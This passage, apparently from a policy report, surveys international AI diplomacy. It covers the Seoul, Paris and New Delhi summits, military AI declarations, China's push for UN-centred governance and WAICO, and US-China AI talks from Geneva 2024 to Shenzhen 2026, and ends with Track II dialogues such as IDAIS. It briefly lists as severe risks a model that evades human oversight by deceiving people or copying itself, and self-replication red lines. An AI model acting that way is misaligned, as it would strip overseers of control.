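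The Seoul ministers' statement is the most specific safety text from the civilian AI summits. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it in full. The ministers agreed to work out thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit.

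China did not sign the ministers' statement, and the public record does not explain why. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says only that Chinese officials attended in person and joined the safety discussion. The leaders' declaration called for AI to "protect and promote democratic values", which Beijing could hardly have endorsed. The ministers' statement, which Saudi Arabia and the UAE both signed, does not include that phrase. The ministers who signed accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of models built in their countries, and planned to share test data through their AI safety institutes. China had no such institute, and it may not have wanted foreign governments to help define when a Chinese model was too dangerous.

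The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed the summit statement and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* called the UK and the United States "notable absences". The statement was mainly about access to AI, jobs and energy. The version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated three days before the summit, had one short paragraph on trust and safety and omitted the Seoul thresholds.

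Britain and the United States gave different reasons for not signing the Paris statement. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and he warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. A year later both countries signed the New Delhi text, which recognises the importance of security in AI systems but does not mention national security either. This makes it hard to fully accept Britain's explanation for not signing in Paris.

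The signatories of the New Delhi declaration supported "industry-led voluntary measures", which suited the United States, and respect for national sovereignty, which suited China. Russia and Iran also signed. An Indian embassy's website lists 89 signatories, while Vikaspedia's later *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the number as 91.

### The meetings on military AI

According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the 2023 Call to Action was modest, and every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia endorsed it. China was already recommending that governments do this work through the UN instead, the South China Morning Post reported in *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

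The Blueprint of 2024 went further, with its supporters agreeing to keep humans in control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Britain co-hosted the meeting and signed the Blueprint. China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial discussion, but Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that China chose not to support the Blueprint.

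The nuclear passage does not explain very well why China stayed out, since Xi accepted much the same principle in his meeting with Biden only two months later. Either Beijing objected to something else, or it preferred to give this assurance directly to Washington rather than at a meeting organised by American allies. China also stayed out of the 2026 text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), which contains no nuclear commitment.

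China and the United States both opted out of the A Coruña declaration on military use of AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), although the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. This may explain why some of the smaller countries didn't sign, but China's and the United States' reasons are unclear.

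The text that the two powers did not support had some practical content. Its supporters agreed to consider voluntary confidence-building measures, including arrangements for communicating in a crisis. They also acknowledged that AI might advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentioned artificial superintelligence. A promise to "consider" a measure is weak, but the idea would have been more useful if the two largest military AI powers had supported it.

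### Inside the scientific report, outside the institute network

China has remained part of the International AI Safety Report, which governments welcomed at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio chaired the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated or supported these experts, according to *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The report also covers Chinese policy, including the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework.

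Rival governments can cooperate more easily on a report like this because it contains no policy recommendations. Stephen Clare, its lead writer, described the aim as a shared evidence base for decisions about AI. A government can accept the evidence and still reject every rule proposed on the basis of it. The report gives negotiators a common description of the technology, but a Chinese expert's contribution doesn't commit Beijing to the findings.

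The network of AI safety institutes requires more trust. It began with a statement of intent to build a network "among key partners", which ten governments and the EU adopted in Seoul in May 2024, without China. They expected to share information about what models can do, monitor incidents and build tests together. The network first met in San Francisco that November. China was not a member and did not yet have a body that claimed to be the equivalent of an institute.

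CnAISDA has filled part of that gap since February 2025. At its launch, it was unclear how much the government supported it. But that July, Huo Fupeng, an official from China's state planning agency, said that its founders had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this as the first public confirmation from an official. The lack of a counterpart is therefore a weaker reason for leaving China out than it was in 2024.

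The remaining reason for leaving China out is security, as it was with the testing group at Bletchley. The Seoul signatories included "research security practices" in their plans. The size of a country's AI industry seems to matter less, since Kenya joined the network without a frontier developer. The drawback of excluding China is that the network develops its shared testing methods without the country whose models most closely rival the American ones.

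### The Chinese companies that made promises at Seoul

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, including one from China, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which makes the GLM models. Two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later. Under the commitments, which no government can enforce, the companies promised to decide in advance which risks they would consider intolerable and to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining how they would measure those risks.

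None of the three Chinese signatories is known to have published such a framework by the deadline. Some signatories from other countries also missed the deadline, so this is poor evidence that Chinese companies are especially unreliable. But without a published framework, outsiders cannot check whether Z.ai, for example, has a point at which it would withhold a model.

More is known about similar promises inside China. Seventeen companies signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, and five more, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, had joined by July 2025. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models and be open about them. The organisers published summaries of 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company. The revised commitments mention "frontier fields" but don't specify which risks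 this covers.

The most detailed Chinese framework of this kind came from the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, rather than from a company that signed at Seoul. The lab published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets red lines and earlier warning thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, and the lab tested 18 models against it. This work shows that Chinese researchers can do what the Seoul commitments require, but it does not oblige Chinese companies to act on the results.

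### Why Beijing prefers the UN

For a few months in 2024, the United States and China seemed to agree on a role for the UN. In March, the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which China co-sponsored. In July, it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, which the United States supported. Both resolutions passed by consensus, covered only civilian uses and created no binding duties. The American text put more weight on safeguards and human rights, while the Chinese text put more weight on access.

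That September, UN members agreed to create two permanent forums. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. All governments can discuss the subject at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's task overlaps with that of Bengio's report, but the UN as a whole approves the panel's members.

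The consensus had ended by the time the two forums were set up. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu backed both forums the next day. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the two speeches.

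China has several reasons to favour the UN. No host can exclude a member, as Britain excluded China from the testing session, and countries do not have to share democratic values to get a seat. Developing countries are a majority in the General Assembly, and many of them want the cheaper technology, training and larger say that Beijing is offering.

The UN's habit of seeking consensus also helps China. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called for an "inclusive and consensus-based" framework for military AI with universal participation, according to Fudan University's summary of his speech, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). An agreement that needed every country's consent could bind more countries than a REAIM text, but China could also block it. Slow negotiations have some appeal for a government that dislikes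 outside scrutiny.

China does not support every proposal that comes through the UN. In 2025, the General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states, including China, voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. The commentary adds that the Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, sponsored the UN's resolutions on military AI. Their sponsorship weakens the argument that China declines to endorse REAIM texts because REAIM competes with the UN.

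Beijing wants to discuss AI directly with Washington as well as work through the UN. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance while repeating that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

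In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters. Chinese officials said it would promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance, and they invited other governments to help design it. That autumn, Xi Jinping said WAICO would bring countries together on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

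At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi promised cooperation through WAICO across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. He called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) interprets WAICO as a way to counterbalance the United States in shaping global norms.

Ma has said that WAICO could complement the UN's work, and it might. The UN has little money and few technical staff for running AI projects in dozens of countries, and a smaller organisation could move faster. But WAICO is hard to reconcile with Beijing's insistence on putting the UN at the centre. China proposed WAICO, offered to host it and will probably have more influence there than in New York or Geneva. Much depends on how its members vote and who pays, and neither is clear from the speeches.

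China has also put forward ideas about safety. The organisers of the 2025 conference issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan alongside the WAICO proposal. It called for shared testing platforms whose results countries would mutually recognise, and for a global system for sharing information on threats. These ideas are more concrete than anything in the New Delhi declaration. But the plan named no government body to carry them out, and the central government did not issue it directly.

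### Trump's rejection of global rules

The difference with Washington was clear in November 2026, when China hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. Trump said that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then told the leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI," using his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)).

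Trump objected to international rules, not to talking with China. He met Xi the same day, and AI was on the agenda. Trump has argued that global governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. A country that believes it is ahead has a reason to avoid rules that others would help write.

Other leaders disagreed with Trump. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the day before that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for international frameworks. Xi urged closer cooperation on AI without giving details, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The American position lets China look like the more cooperative power just by supporting global rules, without having to say which ones it would accept for its own companies.

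### Public goods or a bid to write the rules?

Supporters of China's approach believe it provides public goods to countries that the AI industry has mostly ignored. China and Zambia jointly lead a UN group that promotes training and AI projects in developing countries. Representatives from more than 50 countries and international organisations attended its meeting in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). China's open-weight models are free to download, while the leading American laboratories generally charge for access to theirs. After the United States refused to sign in Paris, analysts quoted by China Daily (2025) argued that Xi's own governance initiative had become more relevant.

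Sceptics think China is trying to write the rules. A company that already meets a standard can sell its products more easily than a competitor that has to adapt. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models and buys Chinese hardware may find it expensive to switch later, and its government may be reluctant to oppose Beijing at the UN. Xi's speeches also serve Chinese trade interests. In Shanghai in 2026, he warned against stretching the idea of national security, a complaint China regularly makes about American export controls.

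Both accounts can be true. States often provide useful things to gain influence, and a free model is just as useful to a Zambian hospital if Beijing hopes for something in return. It would be easier to judge the balance between the two motives if WAICO published its voting rules, or if it became clear whether recipients must buy Chinese technology to get its help. The most telling evidence would be China's acceptance of an international safety standard that placed a real burden on its own developers.

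Governments that are offered AI technology are not necessarily siding with China or the United States. Fortune reports that many people at the New Delhi summit hoped to stop AI's benefits from being concentrated in a handful of American and Chinese companies. To them, China is a possible supplier, but its companies are also part of the concentration they want to prevent.

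## Government talks between the United States and China

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping opened the official US-China channel on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer through government talks. The announcement did not include an agenda or a date for the talks.

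### Geneva, May 2024

Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side, supported by the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration. These details come from the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

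In the newsletter's reading, the United States wanted the Geneva talks to provide a specialised channel on AI safety, misuse and security. China, on this account, saw them mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as the two countries had once used climate talks. China's choice of a regional department for the talks fits that reading. When it held its AI dialogue with Britain a year later, it sent the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, who deals with the subject rather than the region. But a regional department is also the obvious one to follow up a presidential summit, so the choice may be weaker evidence than it seems.

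The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, "including by China", which Geopolitechs takes to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including the chip controls. The two sides also disagreed about global rules. China wanted the UN to have the central role, while the United States preferred to speak loosely of building a "global consensus".

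Afterwards the two governments published separate accounts, but issued no joint statement and announced no project. Both called the talks constructive and said they wanted to continue. The newsletter described it as a meaningful step that they could discuss the subject calmly at all, which is a low standard but a fair one for a first meeting. The governments later agreed to a second round, but Biden's term ended without one.

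### One sentence in Lima

The most specific result of this period came from Biden and Xi themselves, who "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons when they met at the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time American and Chinese leaders had confirmed in formal political language that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself.

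The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either military could still use AI to detect a missile launch, judge whether the warning is real, or recommend a response. A president who relied on a false warning from such a system could start a war by mistake, even with the human control that the statement calls for.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says the statement drew "a clear red line". But in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and says the two sides still need to identify red lines that both can accept. So the statement sets a clear limit on the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but there are few agreed limits on the steps that lead up to it.

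The statement required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. Still, it was unusual for China to agree with the United States on anything about nuclear weapons. Beijing has long resisted American efforts to draw it into formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Given that history, Beijing has reason to suspect that even a harmless statement about AI is a first step towards limits on its missiles.

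The Geneva meeting's contribution to the nuclear agreement is uncertain. Concordia AI's newsletter says the meeting "produced" the agreement (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The meeting did come first, but the presidents' own staff could have negotiated a one-sentence agreement without it.

### The gap, and what ended it

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, many people expected the AI safety talks to resume. His administration was lukewarm, and Geopolitechs says the real bargaining over AI concerned chips and computing power.

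When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, Xi listed AI as a possible area for cooperation, after money laundering and before infectious diseases (Fortune, 2025). According to Sun, both governments said after the meeting that they would pursue cooperation on AI. They did not resume formal talks on its risks.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a jump in hacking ability. Bessent brought it up in a television interview during Trump's visit to Beijing the following month. He called Mythos a "step function jump", predicted similar ones from OpenAI and Google, and said that the "two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said he worried that non-state actors would get hold of such models. Both governments have reason to worry about this, because a criminal group could use the same model against a Chinese bank or an American one.

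Mythos also drew attention in Beijing. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security apparatus, published an essay on the day Trump arrived that used Mythos to illustrate how fast AI was advancing and why its risks had become a global issue.

But some influential people in China had wanted talks before Mythos was known there. AI Safety in China records that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for a return to government talks. In Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Mythos therefore probably explains the change in Washington better than the one in Beijing.

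American confidence may also have helped. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Trump's belief that the United States is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. Trump was already going to Beijing, and leaders on state visits need things to announce.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing between 13 and 15 May. Four days after the visit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with stability for businesses and consumers worldwide and an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

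American goals for the talks have to be inferred from interviews. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices and counted the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements. Trump sounded less sure, telling Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing, then saying he wanted some anyway.

China's official announcement did not specify the scope of the talks. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and for checking the brakes before setting off. The agenda could therefore be broader than keeping AI models away from criminals.

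Chinese scholars were more specific, though they do not speak for the government. Xiao Qian, who works with Sun at Tsinghua, thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and proposed narrow work where interests overlap, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms. She warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Her warning matters because American laboratories and agencies would supply much of the testing experience in any such exchange, and Beijing could easily see their methods as American rules.

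Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They began about two months later than that.

### Talks inside the trade negotiations, September 2026

The first AI talks of Trump's second term took place in the United States on the weekend of 19–20 September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the talks. Their teams also dealt with tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the two countries' trade truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

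Trump and Xi approved the result at their summit in Washington a few days later. They set up the dialogue and agreed to create the incident channel. Their governments also extended the truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) describes this as incremental progress with no major breakthrough.

Someone involved on the Chinese side of the AI talks told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short and the two governments therefore planned to discuss specifics in November.

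### The two accounts side by side

The table compares what each government said in September, what people on each side expected from the next round, and what each said about human control after the Shenzhen meeting in November. The September wording comes from the two official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
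| Official scope | Views on risks and benefits | Views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Expected topics | Testing models before release, keeping human judgement in command, a direct line for serious incidents | Grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, a voice for more countries |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | Bessent: humans involved in all military decisions that AI makes | Xi: AI always under human control |

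The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and Trump later said Xi liked the term, but China's text still says "AI". The difference is mostly harmless because Trump uses the term for AI in general, although it usually means a system far more capable than any human. Drafters of a binding text would have to settle which meaning applies, because an agreement limited to superintelligence in the usual sense might not cover any existing model.

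The expected topics differ more. Bessent listed his topics in a speech on 10 November, which Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes. The Chinese topics come from Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* and rest on that one unnamed person. Both lists include warnings about incidents. Only Bessent's includes exchanging test methods, while the Chinese side wanted first to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Starting with these definitions is sensible, since governments that define "serious" differently will also disagree about when to warn each other, but agreeing on them could take many meetings.

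The Chinese list goes further than the American one on reporting. It says the two sides should agree on how quickly to report an incident, what to share, and what happens if one of them fails to comply. Neither official text mentions deadlines or penalties. The wish to hear from more countries fits China's preference for the UN, but it is unclear how a dialogue between two governments would satisfy that wish.

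Which meeting counts as the first depends on how the dialogue is defined. The 2024 Geneva meeting was the first intergovernmental dialogue, and a Xinhua headline from 29 September 2026 (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026)) still used the phrase "inter-governmental dialogue on AI". China's commerce ministry called the September talks the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The leaders' texts refer to a "next exchange" in November, which implies that the new dialogue had already begun.

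On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting under the new arrangement would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. She did not give a date or say that a first meeting had already happened.

The commerce ministry's qualifying phrase reconciles most of these versions. The Geneva meeting was the first led by diplomats, and the September meeting was the first led by trade negotiators. The numbering could still matter. If the new dialogue continues the old one, either side can treat the Lima sentence as settled and build on it; otherwise, they may have to argue about it again.

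### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, the second day of the APEC summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese readout, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to prevent security risks from AI and ensure it always remains under human control (HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*). In the Chinese account, both sides also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the "constructive relationship" they had announced in May (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). The White House had not published its own account when NDTV published its report.

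The American account therefore came in separate remarks. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he and Xi both thought it would be positive to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what these would involve, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz. The next day, at the White House, he announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails".

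This was a change from May, when Trump doubted that competitors could agree on any guardrails. It also came a day or so after he attacked "globalist" regulation at APEC, though his target was international rules rather than a deal with Xi. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points to pressure at home, where technology outages had led Trump to replace his cyber director. He did not say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them, or how they would apply to the two countries.

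### What Bessent said about military decisions

Bessent gave the only specific account of an agreement in Shenzhen, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA reported the following week.

In the same interview, he described it in three ways that differ in meaning. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

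The first version would forbid a drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle without human approval, but the second and third probably would not, because a strike on one vehicle is hardly a major operation. Both armed forces could accept the weaker versions without changing much, whereas the first might rule out weapons they want to build.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because it covers an officer who has only ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. By Trump's account, he and Xi had not defined the safeguards they discussed.

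The Chinese readout neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's account. Xi's sentence covers both civilian and military AI, and describes what the two countries should do rather than what they have agreed. Most likely, the leaders discussed human control, Xi endorsed the principle in general terms, and Bessent presented a stronger version focused more on military AI to an American audience. Xi may instead have agreed to exactly what Bessent described but preferred not to publish it. A Chinese official repeating the military wording in public would largely settle the question.

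If Bessent is right, the understanding goes beyond the nuclear principle agreed in Lima and also covers conventional forces. Sun had suggested in May extending that principle to other strategic weapons, but he thought unofficial experts should begin by working on the definitions. He also advised both governments to deepen the principles they already shared before starting substantive military talks. The leaders seem to have adopted a broader principle in Shenzhen without first working out the definitions.

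### Putin and the three-way meeting

Later on 19 November, Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi. Trump and Putin had come up with the idea for the three-way meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Making history’* (2026), and each leader had a different agenda. Trump presented the meeting as an effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Putin, whom many governments have shunned over the war in Ukraine, gained equal standing with the other two leaders.

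Putin said afterwards that the three had discussed threats from AI (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026)). He said they broadly agreed to pay attention to certain areas of AI use to prevent security threats. He did not name the areas, and agreeing to pay attention to them does not commit the three to any action.

The joint declaration was about other matters. The three governments reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and made no arms control commitments. The declaration also covered fuel supplies, UN reform and limits on international courts, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*.

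The meeting was a missed opportunity to extend the Lima principle. Sun had proposed that China and the United States ask other nuclear powers, including Russia, to accept human control over nuclear weapons. The three largest nuclear powers were meeting and already restating an old sentence about nuclear war, so they could easily have added one about AI. The promised nuclear dialogue would be the natural place to try again, if it happens.

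### Did the dialogue meet in November?

The AI dialogue is for officials, so the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen was not a session of it. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Officials had been discussing the agenda and the list of participants in person and online.

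Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) urges the two governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. On 24 November, a caption in the piece still described the session as planned for that month. It is unclear whether the officials met on the 27th. The date comes from one newspaper, and neither government is known to have announced a result by early December.

If the two governments missed the date, the problems left over from September, including what counts as a serious incident, would still be unresolved when Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. The delay would not prove that the dialogue had failed, since its first session also came about two months late.

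### From diplomats to trade negotiators

Diplomats and security officials ran the talks in 2024. Bessent and He Lifeng led them in 2026, and China's commerce ministry, which had not taken part in Geneva, reported the results.

The change gives the talks more authority. In 2024, a single department of the foreign ministry led the talks for China and had to rely on other ministries that it could not command. As a vice premier, He Lifeng outranks all of them and is better placed to get the internet regulator or the industry ministry to carry out what he agrees to. Bessent is the leading American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

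Expertise is a weaker point, since neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry tests AI models or commands troops. Bessent and He can bring in people who do, but someone has to decide that a technical question deserves time in a meeting that also covers tariffs.

The two defence ministries have their own working group on crisis communication, which met for the fourth time in Washington on 2–3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Its members would be far better qualified than trade officials to work out what counts as a "major" military operation under the military understanding, but neither government has said publicly that it will give them the job.

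Including AI in the trade talks also makes it easier to use as leverage. China could offer cooperation on safety in return for better access to chips, or withhold it when Washington tightens the rules. On the American side, the same people handle both AI talks and chip controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip restrictions that the Commerce Department issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI, a modest sign that the dialogue can survive a trade dispute. It will face a harder test when the trade truce expires, on 10 January 2027 according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

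## Unofficial talks between scientists and former officials

American and Chinese officials held no formal dialogue on AI risks between the Geneva meeting of May 2024 and the trade talks of September 2026, but scientists, former officials and think-tank researchers from the two countries kept meeting. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes unofficial talks as often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange". Its writers had an interest in saying so, but the gap in official talks supports the claim.

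### How an unofficial dialogue works

Unofficial talks have to be convened by someone without a government post. The best-known series of talks between scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Its four conveners were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. FAR AI, a Californian non-profit, organised the event with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Foundations, universities and non-profits usually pay for such meetings, so no government is responsible for what the participants say.

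The hosts also choose the guests. They look for people who know the subject and whom officials at home listen to, but who can still sign a text in their own name.

Most dialogues forbid participants to attribute remarks. Under the Chatham House rule, people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else attended. This lets a retired official admit a weakness in his side's position, or float an offer that his government can later disown. In July 2025, Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, held under this rule.

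Often the only public record of these talks is a joint statement. At the second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on a statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. Such quick agreement on a text about catastrophic risk suggests that the organisers arrived with a draft.

Presenting a text in person is the most direct way to reach a government. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account and does not name the officials. Prominent guests can also get meetings with senior officials. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton visited Shanghai in July 2025, he met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of China's Politburo. The official summaries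 say that they discussed AI safety but do not specify which risks.

Some meetings skip these steps by inviting officials. In August 2026, representatives of Chinese government agencies and think tanks met in Beijing with Americans from the Asia Society and other organizations, with AI on the agenda (MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)). It was the third meeting of a Track 1.5 series that began in 2023.

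### Why Chinese participants are rarely independent

Academics at China's state universities generally need approval to join a sensitive foreign dialogue, and other participants are even closer to the government. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) signed the IDAIS statement of July 2025. CAICT advises the government on policy and helps set China's AI standards. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three of the IDAIS statements.

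These ties allow a CAICT researcher who comes home convinced that a danger is real to raise it with people who write the tests. Kyle Chan of Brookings says of official talks that a "green light from the top in China" matters because it shows others that they may engage (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Permission to attend unofficial talks probably sends a similar but weaker signal.

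A drawback of these talks is that foreign participants cannot easily tell whether their Chinese counterparts are saying what they believe or what they have been told to say. A Chinese professor who defends Beijing's position may believe in it, or may defend it because he knows a colleague will report the conversation. A Chinese participant's signature on a joint statement is therefore weak evidence of what that person thinks, though it is fair evidence that the authorities do not object to the text.

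Some participants from outside China also have ties to companies or governments. The IDAIS signatories include a researcher at Anthropic, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, and a Singaporean government official, who signed in Venice. But American academics can publicly criticize the US government's AI policy without asking permission, and many do.

### How the IDAIS statements changed

IDAIS has met five times, most recently in London in April 2026. It uses "red line" in its statements to mean something that no AI system should be able or allowed to do.

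| Meeting | Red lines | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Asks for them but names none | Registration of powerful models; shutdown of any that cross a line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Names five | Access to world markets only for countries whose rules pass an international audit |
| Venice, September 2024 | Refers back to Beijing's | Early-warning thresholds, emergency plans, research on verification |
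| Shanghai, July 2025 | Asks for verifiable lines on behaviour | Safety assurance from developers; systems that are safe by design |
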